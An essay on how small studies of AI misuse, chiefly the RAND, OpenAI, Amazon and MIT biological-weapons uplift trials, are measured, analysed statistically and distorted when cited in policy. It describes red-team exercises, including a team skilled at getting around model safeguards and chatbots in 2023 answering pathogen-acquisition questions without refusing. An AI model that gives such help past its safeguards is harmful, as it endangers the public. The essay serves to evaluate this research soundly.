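# How small studies of AI misuse are cited in policy arguments

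## What misuse studies measure and where policymakers use them

AI misuse studies test whether artificial intelligence helps people do serious harm. Most concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The longest-running research is on biological weapons; other studies cover cyberattacks, fraud and political persuasion. The studies are few, mostly small and often preliminary. Lawmakers, government scientists, AI companies and campaigners still cite them when they argue about how tightly to control the technology, because there is little other evidence. Many of those arguments depend on what the studies compared.

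### The vocabulary of a trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners repair things. They recruit sixty people who have never opened a radio, give each of them a broken one, and randomly assign them to two groups of thirty, called *arms*. One arm may use the internet and a chatbot, while the other, the *control group*, may use only the internet. Before the trial starts, the researchers write down the *endpoint*, which is the outcome they will measure, such as whether the radio plays after three hours. They may add secondary endpoints, such as how many steps of the repair each person completed.

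If 9 of the 30 people in the control group fix the radio, and 12 of the 30 with the chatbot do, the trial's estimate of *uplift* is 10 percentage points. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with an AI system and what they can do with the tools they would otherwise have. An experiment that measures it this way is called a *human uplift study*. Without the control group, the researchers would know only that 12 of 30 beginners fixed a radio with a chatbot's help, and they might credit the chatbot with all 12 successes.

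The same absolute gain can produce very different ratios. Three more people succeeding is an increase of a third if the number rises from 9 to 12, but a fourfold increase if it rises from 1 to 4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on a set of computer-based biology tasks. Readers still need the control group's score to know what that means in practice.

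The word "uplift" is ambiguous and can be misleading. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how organisations use it. The research institute RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute means help for people with bad intentions. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these experiments find that AI does not improve performance. The name is still used, even though a measured uplift can be zero or negative.

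Most trials measure the effect of having *access* to AI, which depends on how participants use it. Practitioners consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, said that participants often use the AI less than researchers expect and sometimes rely on it too much.

*Marginal risk* is a wider idea than uplift. It means the risk an AI system adds to what existing technology already makes possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so a developer can't take back a release. The paper examined seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly did not assess marginal risk clearly. One reason is that uplift is only part of marginal risk. If a chatbot helps people repair radios, the number of extra working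 radios in a town depends on how much it helps, how many people try a repair, and whether the town already had a good repair shop. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps that Kapoor and colleagues ask for: specify the threat, work out the existing risk and defences, give evidence of the added risk, judge how hard it would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties. An uplift study provides evidence about the added risk but covers little else on that list.

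An Amazon study shows that a model's ability can differ greatly from the uplift it gives users. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, with or without an unreleased model, for specialists to grade. The graders judged the model's instruction expert-level in 69 percent of cases in the chemical domain. But only the radiological plans passed the study's test for material uplift over ordinary internet search, which required a difference that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. A reader who saw only the 69 percent figure could conclude that the study had found material uplift in the chemical domain.

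### Kinds of evidence

Policy texts tend to use one word, "evaluations" or "evals", for very different kinds of work. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that people in the industry mostly use it to mean benchmarks, while others use it for everything from automated quizzes to experiments on people. The term covers at least five kinds of evidence.

In **expert probing**, which the industry calls red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model. Probing can show that a model can give such help, but not how much the help would benefit a typical user. Researchers also use "red team" for people playing attackers in a controlled experiment. RAND's best-known exercise, for instance, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan with or without a language model, which makes it a small uplift study.

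A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and good for comparing models, but they cannot show what a person could do with the answers. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, leading models were already getting near-perfect scores in 2023 on two of the most common biology quizzes. Those scores did not show whether a novice could run an experiment. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) announced a review mostly about the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk.

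**Human uplift studies on paper tasks** ask participants to write a plan or answer questions, and experts grade the result. The Amazon study is one example. Another is a 100-person test by OpenAI, which found at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain from GPT-4. Such studies can show whether AI improves what people write, but not whether the plan would work. Amazon's graders had to estimate the chances of success, and Gupta and colleagues describe those estimates as "projective rather than empirically grounded".

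In a **wet-lab study**, participants do physical laboratory work on tasks that stand in for parts of a dangerous process. Such a study can show whether AI helps people with lab work, including the hand skills that written tests can't measure, but not how someone would fare over a complete weapons effort lasting months. The largest so far had 153 novices.

**Records of real misuse** come mostly from the companies whose products people misused. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. Such records can show that people try to misuse AI and how they do it, but not how common the attempts are or whether the same people would have got as far without AI. Anthropic itself warned, in a statement that WDBO carried, that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the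 most notable ones it had found. The records are also more informative in some fields than in others. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University pointed out to Transformer that cybersecurity researchers have a huge number of successful and failed attacks to study, while there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological ones in history.

### Why the samples are small

Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift. Two had at least 100 participants. The others include a classroom exercise with about three groups of students, laboratory studies with eight and ten people, and a trial with 30. Human uplift studies in general are somewhat larger. Paskov and colleagues found a median of 110 participants across 16 such studies, in fields from biology to software engineering.

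Cost is a big reason these studies are small. To get 527 usable participants, the Amazon team invited more than 7,000 people and checked over 2,000 registrations by hand. Participants worked for six hours, and some came back for four more. Then 67 specialists graded the plans, with four to six assessments of each. People with a doctorate in the right science or a decade of counterterrorism work are scarce and expensive, and doubling the number of participants roughly doubles the specialists' work. Laboratory trials add the cost of equipment, materials and supervision.

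Ethical limits affect the design of these studies more than their sample size. Experiments on people usually need a review board's approval, and no board could approve the experiment that would settle the question, in which participants actually carry out an attack. Researchers therefore substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones, and students or professionals for terrorists, whom they cannot recruit. Adding more students would not make the sample more representative of terrorists.

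Secrecy makes it hard to combine the findings of small studies. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them, and three of those studies will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons. Published accounts often leave out basic details. One expert complained that they could not tell from a company's report whether participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether the test was a multiple-choice exam.

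A rigorous trial of a long task can take months or years from design to publication, and developers update their models in the meantime, sometimes without notice, so a sound result can already be out of date when it is published. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that "the same exact model" had begun refusing far more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. Researchers can't simply rerun a trial on a newer system, as they could a benchmark, because they would have to find new participants. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models used then had often given novices wrong advice, and that 2026 models did better.

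The meaning of an "internet only" control group has also changed since 2023. Ordinary search pages now open with AI-written summaries, so researchers have to deliberately keep AI out of the control group, and a group without any AI resembles real life less every year.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a ten-person pilot, argues that a good study should describe in detail how AI changes what people do at each step, rather than aim for a single yes-or-no test of whether uplift occurred. That seems a reasonable goal for a scientist, but policymakers generally want a yes-or-no answer.

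### Where the citations appear

Misuse studies are cited most visibly in debates over bills and in hearings. Supporters of a bill cite a study as evidence that a danger is real and near, and opponents cite another as evidence that it is not. Witnesses have only minutes to speak, which favours citing a single study with a memorable result. Some laws then call for more testing. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations.

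Government reports use the studies to describe the state of the evidence, and the reports' wording can then appear in legislation and speeches. In the United States, a 2023 executive order told the Department of Commerce to prepare a report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the research at the time could not yet establish the models' marginal risk.

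AI companies use the studies in their safety frameworks, documents in which they commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. They use the results directly in decisions. After the radiological result, for example, Amazon retrained its model, updated its content filters and repeated the test before wider release.

Advocacy papers, from think tanks, campaign groups and academics with a position to argue, cite the studies to support or oppose a particular policy. The dispute over open-weight models has produced many. Kapoor and colleagues list works that argue such models could help people make biological weapons, including the MIT classroom exercise and Sandbrink (2023), *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Sandbrink ran no experiment, called the risks in the article "still largely speculative", and pointed out that the MIT exercise had no group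 attempting the same task with only the internet, but readers cannot tell this from the citations alone.

### Overclaiming and underclaiming

*Overclaiming* means stating more risk, or more certainty of risk, than the cited evidence supports, and *underclaiming* means stating less risk, or more certainty of safety. Both are judged against the cited evidence, not the true level of risk. In the radio trial, which had 9 successes against 12, "Chatbots enable beginners to repair radios" overclaims because most of the beginners with a chatbot failed and the gap between the groups could easily be chance. "Chatbots are no help with repairs" underclaims because sixty people are too few to rule out a useful effect. If a trial with six thousand people later found a large benefit, the first claim would turn out to be true, but it would still misstate the results of the sixty-person trial.

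The same study can be wrongly cited for opposite claims. Someone could cite the Amazon paper as evidence that "AI gives terrorists expert-level instruction", leaving out the comparison with internet search. Someone else could cite it as evidence that "AI does not help with biological weapons", even though it covered only one unreleased model, one scenario and a set of written plans. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly noted that, in trials generally, finding no uplift on one pathway to harm does not rule out uplift on untested pathways.

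Small changes in wording can change what a report appears to show. In its story on Anthropic's September 2026 report, WDBO wrote that the company had blocked, among other things, "research that could have led to biological weapons". According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the same report contains cases in which scientific researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons". If WDBO's account is accurate, the Examiner's overstates the report by presenting something that might have happened as already under way.

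Some misdescriptions favor neither side of a policy argument. *Citation distortion* is a change in a finding's meaning or strength as later documents cite it, and specialists do it too. In their review of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's evaluation relied on qualitative judgments without a control group, but a table at the back of their paper correctly lists it as a randomized trial with 100 participants.

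## What a small sample can and cannot show

In the radio trial, 12 of the 30 beginners with a chatbot fixed their radios, against 9 of the 30 without one. If the chatbot made no difference, the same 21 people would have succeeded in either group. Randomly splitting the 60 beginners into two groups of 30 would then produce a difference of three or more successes about 59 percent of the time. That frequency, 0.59, is the trial's *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the chatbot had no effect and the calculation's other assumptions are correct. Researchers conventionally call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is below 0.05.

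The calculation behind the p-value of 0.59 assumed that the chatbot was useless, so 0.59 can't be the probability that it is useless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this mistake first in a list of 25 misinterpretations. The list also includes the belief that a non-significant result means a small effect, when in a small study even a large effect can fail to reach statistical significance. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found these mistakes widespread even among people with advanced statistical education.

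A *confidence interval* is usually more informative. It is the range of effect sizes that would each get a p-value above 0.05 if tested against the data. For the radio trial, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly -14 to +34 percentage points, so the results are compatible with a chatbot that lowers the success rate and with one that more than doubles it. The "95 percent" describes the method, which over many valid studies would produce intervals that contain the true effect about 95 percent of the time.

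Two studies from January 2024 reported null results, which others later cited as evidence of safety. Both tested AI models from 2023, so their results are out of date as measurements of AI. RAND, which ran one of the studies, has since published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). But the two older reports contain enough detail for readers to check the statistics.

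### Twelve plans

RAND's study was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

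Eight judges, half of them experts in biology and half in security, graded the plans on a nine-point scale for biological and operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a plan couldn't make up for hopeless biology with good logistics. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with two 3s gets 3. These are the results:

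| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on average than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

RAND's exercise involved 36 people, up to 2,880 hours of their work and eight judges for every plan, but the comparison rests on twelve results, four in each arm, because RAND assigned AI access to teams and each team produced one plan. One skilled member can make a whole team succeed, and counting each teammate separately would record that success several times. Extra judges make each plan's score more reliable, but they don't add more plans. Statisticians call what a study compares its *unit of analysis*. In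 RAND's study that is the team, and counting people instead would make the intervals far too narrow.

Scores also vary a great deal between teams. RAND added three teams to the third scenario: two whose members had little experience of biology or AI, and one whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards. As a result, three teams worked on the same scenario with the same model, LLM B, and they scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was about four points, while the average difference RAND was trying to interpret was about half a point.

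The best score in the exercise, 5.24, is probably somewhat too high. That team started late, only four judges graded its plan, and the plan did not go through the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition seemed to matter more than access to AI. They attributed the top team's success in biology to diligent reading of published research, with little help from the model.

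Specialists have already misreported some of this. Walsh (2024), in an otherwise careful review of both studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the top team was skilled at reading the literature about language models, but the literature was about biology. Gupta and colleagues describe the RAND exercise twice in one paragraph, the second time as if it were a separate, two-arm test of GPT-4. The exercise had three arms, and RAND never named the models.

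### From p-values to intervals

RAND reported p-values but not confidence intervals, which a reader can roughly estimate using the *standard error*. This measures how much the difference between two groups would vary if someone repeated the study many times. LLM A's p-value of 0.87 corresponds, on the normal curve, to a difference about 0.164 standard errors from zero. The difference was 0.12 points, so one standard error is 0.12 / 0.164, or about 0.73 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about -1.3 to +1.6 points. For LLM B, p = 0.25 corresponds to 1.15 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.49 points and the interval is about -1.5 to +0.4.

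These intervals are approximate and slightly too narrow, because the normal curve suits large samples and four teams are too few to show reliably how much teams vary. The report prints all twelve scores, so readers can redo the calculation with the *t*-distribution, which allows for that extra uncertainty. The intervals then widen to about -1.8 to +2.0 for LLM A and -1.6 to +0.5 for LLM B.

The data for LLM A do not rule out a two-point improvement, which would be large on this scale. It would raise the internet-only average from 3.52, between "significant flaws" and "multiple flaws", to 5.52, between "several modest flaws" and "only minor flaws". Testing the hypothesis that LLM A improves plans by one point gives a p-value of about 0.27, slightly higher than the 0.25 that RAND reported for the hypothesis that LLM B has no effect.

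The study still provides some evidence against a large average benefit from these two models, although that evidence depends on a calculation from twelve numbers. The interval for LLM B ends only half a point above zero, and pooling the eight AI-assisted teams gives an interval of about -1.2 to +0.8.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of significance might be due to the small sample, and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But they also wrote in their key findings that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" what the models could assist with, which the scores alone can't support. No plan reached the satisfactory part of the scale, including those from the internet-only teams, so the low scores show that planning is hard but are little evidence about AI.

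The better support comes from chat logs and interviews. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more freely, but its users spent time checking its answers. According to Walsh, the authors concluded in the report and an accompanying press release that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, since the teams had only written plans.

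### Fifty comparisons

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had many more participants, and they worked alone. Fifty were biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. The experts got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students got the ordinary one. Each person completed five written tasks, which specialists graded without knowing who had used the model.

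On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, although OpenAI warned that this might only reflect longer answers, because people searching the web don't write down every detail they find. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes fifty comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect on anything, each test would still have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and fifty independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 92 percent of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with fifty tests a p-value has to be below 0.001 instead of 0.05. OpenAI did not say how many tests its correction covered. For the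 ten accuracy comparisons alone, the threshold would have been 0.005.

OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its report that the difference would have been statistically significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed to adjust for multiple comparisons.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, criticized the correction in that footnote. He argued that Bonferroni is meant for studies that test a great many correlations and report whichever one looks interesting. OpenAI had one question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate, and one simple test would have answered it. In his view, the company had underreported a risk, probably by accident, by using a correction it didn't need. He added that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks at the level OpenAI treated as concerning, a score of at least 8 out of 10. If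 each task were a coin toss, the GPT-4 group would come out ahead on all five only one time in 32.

Marcus is mostly right about the main point. Total accuracy was the natural outcome to test, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as different scores for the same people usually are. The coin-toss argument is weaker because the same 25 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger virologists, it would tend to do better on all five.

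There is also the question of when someone picked the test. A single test needs no correction if the researchers committed to it before seeing the data, and OpenAI's report mentions no such commitment. (Marcus also complained that OpenAI hadn't said which test it used. The appendix does say: one-sided *t*-tests, which look only for improvement and so reach significance more easily. If the test of total accuracy was one-sided too, a two-sided version might have missed the threshold.)

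OpenAI's own reasoning was closer to Marcus's than his essay suggests. The company wrote that standard statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas in testing for dangerous abilities a false negative could do much more harm. It interpreted its results to mean that GPT-4 without refusals "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". But in the summary at the top of the report, OpenAI says that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". A non-significant test doesn't justify "at most", which is a claim about the upper end of a confidence interval. Marcus quotes a Bloomberg story that repeated the phrase, saying that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk.

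Vaccaro, Song and colleagues agree in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that strict corrections can hide real risks. They recommend publishing p-values with and without the correction, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals, so that readers can judge for themselves. They argue that researchers who want to claim that a model is safe should run an *equivalence test*, which means deciding in advance how large an effect would matter and then testing whether the data rule out anything that large. If the limit were a gain of one point on RAND's scale, the published scores would rule out a gain that large for LLM B but not for LLM A.

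The argument isn't over, since Gupta and colleagues still applied a Bonferroni correction in Amazon's 2026 study. To find material uplift, they also required a gain of at least 10 percent of the scale, both when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Such a strict rule can make sense for a company deciding whether to delay a product, because it prevents a stray result from causing a delay. But each added requirement also makes a real effect easier to miss, so a finding of "no material uplift" under this rule is less reassuring than it sounds.

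### How many people would be enough

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects, and the correction made effects even harder to detect. With 25 people in each group and the ordinary threshold of 0.05, a one-sided test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average.) At a threshold of 0.001, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

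Marcus pointed to one task on which 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He correctly called this a fourfold increase, but if the five high scorers were split at random between the two groups, a gap at least this large would appear in one direction or the other about 35 percent of the time. He also chose this result from ten combinations of task and group, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to account for that kind of selection.

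Still, a rise from 4 to 16 percent would matter if it were real. The number of people needed in each group to compare two success rates is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power. With rates of 0.04 and 0.16:

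*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0384 + 0.1344) / 0.12² ≈ 7.84 × 12 ≈ 94.1

Rounding up gives 95 experts per group, or 190 in all, compared with OpenAI's 50. With 25 per group, the test that corresponds to shuffling cards (Fisher's exact test) would detect a true difference of this size only about one time in nine. Vaccaro and colleagues think studies of dangerous abilities should aim for 95 percent power, because the consequences of missing a real effect are so serious. That raises *z*₂ to 1.645 and the requirement to 156 people per group.

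The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so the required sample grows very quickly as the effect shrinks. RAND's report seems to underestimate this growth. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting the 0.22-point deficit of the AI-assisted teams would take a sample ten times as large. By the square rule, it would take about twenty times as many teams. Their claim about the 1.0-point change is also generous, because one point is roughly the threshold for statistical significance. If the true effect were exactly one point, about half of all such studies would miss it.

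Recruiting hundreds of experts is expensive, and OpenAI deliberately limited its numbers because every repetition of the test exposes a new group of people to information about biological threats. Rare successes are also a problem, even in the 153-person laboratory trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sensibly holds that small studies can still be informative if the people running them don't overstate the results.

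### When a small study does find something

A significant result from a small study is likely to exaggerate the effect, though it can seem especially impressive because the effect showed up despite the odds. Suppose that GPT-4 really does raise the experts' success rate from 4 to 16 percent, a gain of 12 percentage points. With 25 experts in each group, the smallest gap that can reach significance on Fisher's test is six people, or 24 points. A trial that measured the true gain would therefore produce a null result, and any significant gain would be at least twice the true one.

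In the RAND study, only average differences of about one point or more could reach statistical significance. If AI truly improved the plans by 0.3 points, any significant improvement the study measured would have been at least three times the true one. Fewer than one in ten repetitions of the study would have produced a significant result, and a few of those would have shown AI making the plans worse.

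Selective citation can exaggerate an effect even when every researcher is honest. If ten research teams each run a small trial and people cite only the one that reached significance, the effect they cite will be twice its real size. If someone then repeats that trial with another 25 people per group, the odds are about eight to one that the repeat will find nothing significant, and people who already doubted the effect will cite it as a refutation.

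## How a classroom exercise became evidence for legislation

Citing only the trial that reached significance misleads readers even if every citation is accurate. Citations can also distort a study's findings without anyone making up a number. Suppose the report on the sixty-person radio trial ends with the sentence "Chatbots may help some beginners repair radios." A journalist leaves out "may" and "some" and writes that chatbots help beginners repair radios. A think tank turns a warning about what chatbots could do into a statement about what they can do. A campaigner reports the successes with a chatbot but omits the control group.

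Repetition can also mislead. If three reviews cite the radio trial, and four policy papers each cite all three reviews, there are 15 citations. A reader may take them for a body of research, but they all trace back to one trial of sixty people.

### Muscle proteins and painkillers

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, measured these effects in neurology papers about the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also injures the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the belief, linked by 675 citations. Four influential papers contained data that supported it, and six contained data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten, a pattern Greenberg calls *citation bias*.

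Much of the apparent support came from papers with no relevant data, a pattern Greenberg calls *amplification*. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, but the number of citation chains they formed rose 777-fold, to 220,553. About 95 percent of all chains passed through four review articles by one research group.

Other citations changed what the cited paper had said. One paper had reported no trace of the protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the belief (*citation diversion*). Researchers had also suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited them for the claim, stated as fact, that the deposits come first (*citation transmutation*). Of the 37 citations offered for this claim, nine led to papers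 that didn't discuss timing. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant applications that relied on the belief, and found biased or invented support in eight. None of this shows that the belief is false, and Greenberg did no experiments to test it.

The best-known case is a five-sentence letter about painkillers that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in 1980. Two Boston researchers, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, had looked through hospital records. Of 11,882 patients who received a narcotic in hospital, they found only four well-documented cases of addiction among people with no history of it. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) tracked down 608 later citations of the letter. Of these, 439 (72 percent) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 percent) didn't mention that the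 patients had been in hospital, although doctors were by then prescribing opioids for months of chronic pain at home. Other letters from the same weeks had a median of 11 citations.

It is less certain how much harm the misreading did. Leung and colleagues believe it contributed to the North American opioid crisis. One of them, David Juurlink, told CBS News that the letter was "the key bit of literature" manufacturers used to reassure front-line doctors. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence* lists the letter among the articles that industry documents cited for the claim that prescribed opioids are "rarely" addictive. But in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) thought the letter alone was unlikely to have had a profound effect on medical care.

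The opioid citations understated a danger, but citation bias can also favor alarming findings. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* examined research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and found that papers concluding the chemical was harmful were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that found no harm.

### One hour at MIT

The MIT classroom exercise often cited in arguments about open-weight models took place in a course called Safeguarding the Future. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues) reported the results in June 2023. ("Dual-use" technology can be used for good or for harm.) Students without a scientific background and some instructors formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer, an hour, and a choice of chatbots that included GPT-4, GPT-3.5,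 Bing and Bard. Their task was to get the chatbots to guide them through finding and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic.

The chatbots named several viruses and pointed the groups to published information about obtaining them. At the end of the hour the groups reported what they had learned, and the paper is based on those reports. Nobody did laboratory work, and the paper includes no independent grading of the chatbots' answers.

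The exercise had no comparison group that used only the internet, so it can't show how much the chatbots added. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, which makes it hard to tell what came from the chatbots. They weren't typical novices, since they had already heard experts on biological risk speak in the course.

Soice and colleagues were open about most of this. In the methods section, near the end, they call their work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They also write that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", although they attribute this mainly to how little the public knows about which viruses could cause one.

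The abstract gives a different impression. It says the results suggest that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to novices, once someone has credibly identified such agents. According to the paper, none of the viruses the chatbots suggested met that condition. One would certainly cause a pandemic if someone released it, but the paper describes it as out of reach for non-scientists and the others as unlikely to cause a pandemic. But a reader in a hurry will remember "widely accessible". The first distortion in this chain therefore happened within the paper itself, between the methods section and the abstract.

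The exercise did provide decent evidence that chatbot safeguards were weak. The chatbots answered most of the questions freely, and one group met no refusals at all. Even without a control group, this shows that the safety training of several popular chatbots in 2023 didn't stop them from discussing these subjects with strangers. There would be little to criticize if later authors had cited the exercise for this.

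### What later authors made of it

Most citations of the MIT paper used it as evidence of something closer to uplift. Later the same month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which states that AIs "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". The next sentence cites the MIT paper for the claim that chatbots like ChatGPT can provide step-by-step instructions for creating dangerous pathogens. But Soice and colleagues wrote that the students had no time to ask a chatbot to walk them through a procedure. The detailed instructions that Soice and colleagues mention were in published scientific papers the chatbots had found.

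A few months later, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a long policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that some AI models "likely to be developed in the near future" may be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. They cited the MIT exercise twice, once in connection with models that could "materially assist" the development of biological weapons, and once for the idea that models could "reduce the human expertise required" for dual-use research. The exercise could not show such a reduction because it had no baseline for comparison.

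The GovAI paper also cited Sandbrink's article on AI and biological misuse and a statement from a project called Helena Biosecurity, both of which cite the MIT exercise too. A reader who followed the GovAI footnotes would therefore reach the same one-hour classroom exercise by three routes. Greenberg's diagrams show the same pattern on a far larger scale.

Two years later, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) described the exercise without exaggerating it. It still used the phrase "Demonstrations have shown", but claimed only that students without a biology background had used chatbots to "rapidly gather sensitive information", which is roughly what happened. It also mentioned in the same passage that turning the information into a pathogen would take laboratory skills, and that a US commission had found no meaningful increase in risk over existing sources of information as of late 2024.

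### The Senate press releases

In July 2023, a month after the MIT paper came out, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and biological threats. The press release from the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023) mentioned only "increasing warnings" that AI "may assist in the development of chemical and biological weapons" and cited no studies.

The senators reintroduced one of the bills in February 2025. This time the press release from Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), had a background section that cited research. One study, "conducted by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology", had found that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses highlighted as pandemic threats".

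Budd's staff may have taken this sentence directly from the MIT paper, and probably didn't get it from the Center for AI Safety or GovAI. It closely follows the two-sentence summary below the paper's abstract, which warns that AI "threatens to allow people without laboratory training to identify, acquire, and release viruses" and describes the viruses as "highlighted as pandemic threats".

The press release presented a threat as a finding. It also replaced "identify, acquire, and release" with "develop", which sounds as though the students made a virus, or could have, when they typed questions for an hour. It didn't mention the size of the exercise or the lack of a comparison. Students mostly took part in the study rather than conducting it, although some may also have been authors. Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab conceived the study and drafted the paper.

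In fairness to the staff, the paper makes a strong claim itself. In their discussion section, Soice and colleagues write that students with no relevant background "can use LLM chatbots to walk them through" identifying and acquiring known pathogens. "Can help" is no stronger than that. The staff also end the release's summary of the research cautiously, writing that these papers "suggest that there is a potential" for AI to be used to develop weapons. That is a reasonable reading of the papers, but it doesn't match the sentence about the students a few lines earlier.

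The release gives the wrong date for the other study it cites. Budd's staff described a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about using AI to design chemical weapons. This appears to be the 2022 paper by Urbina and colleagues, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) dates correctly. Urbina and colleagues showed that someone could use drug-discovery software to design toxic compounds.

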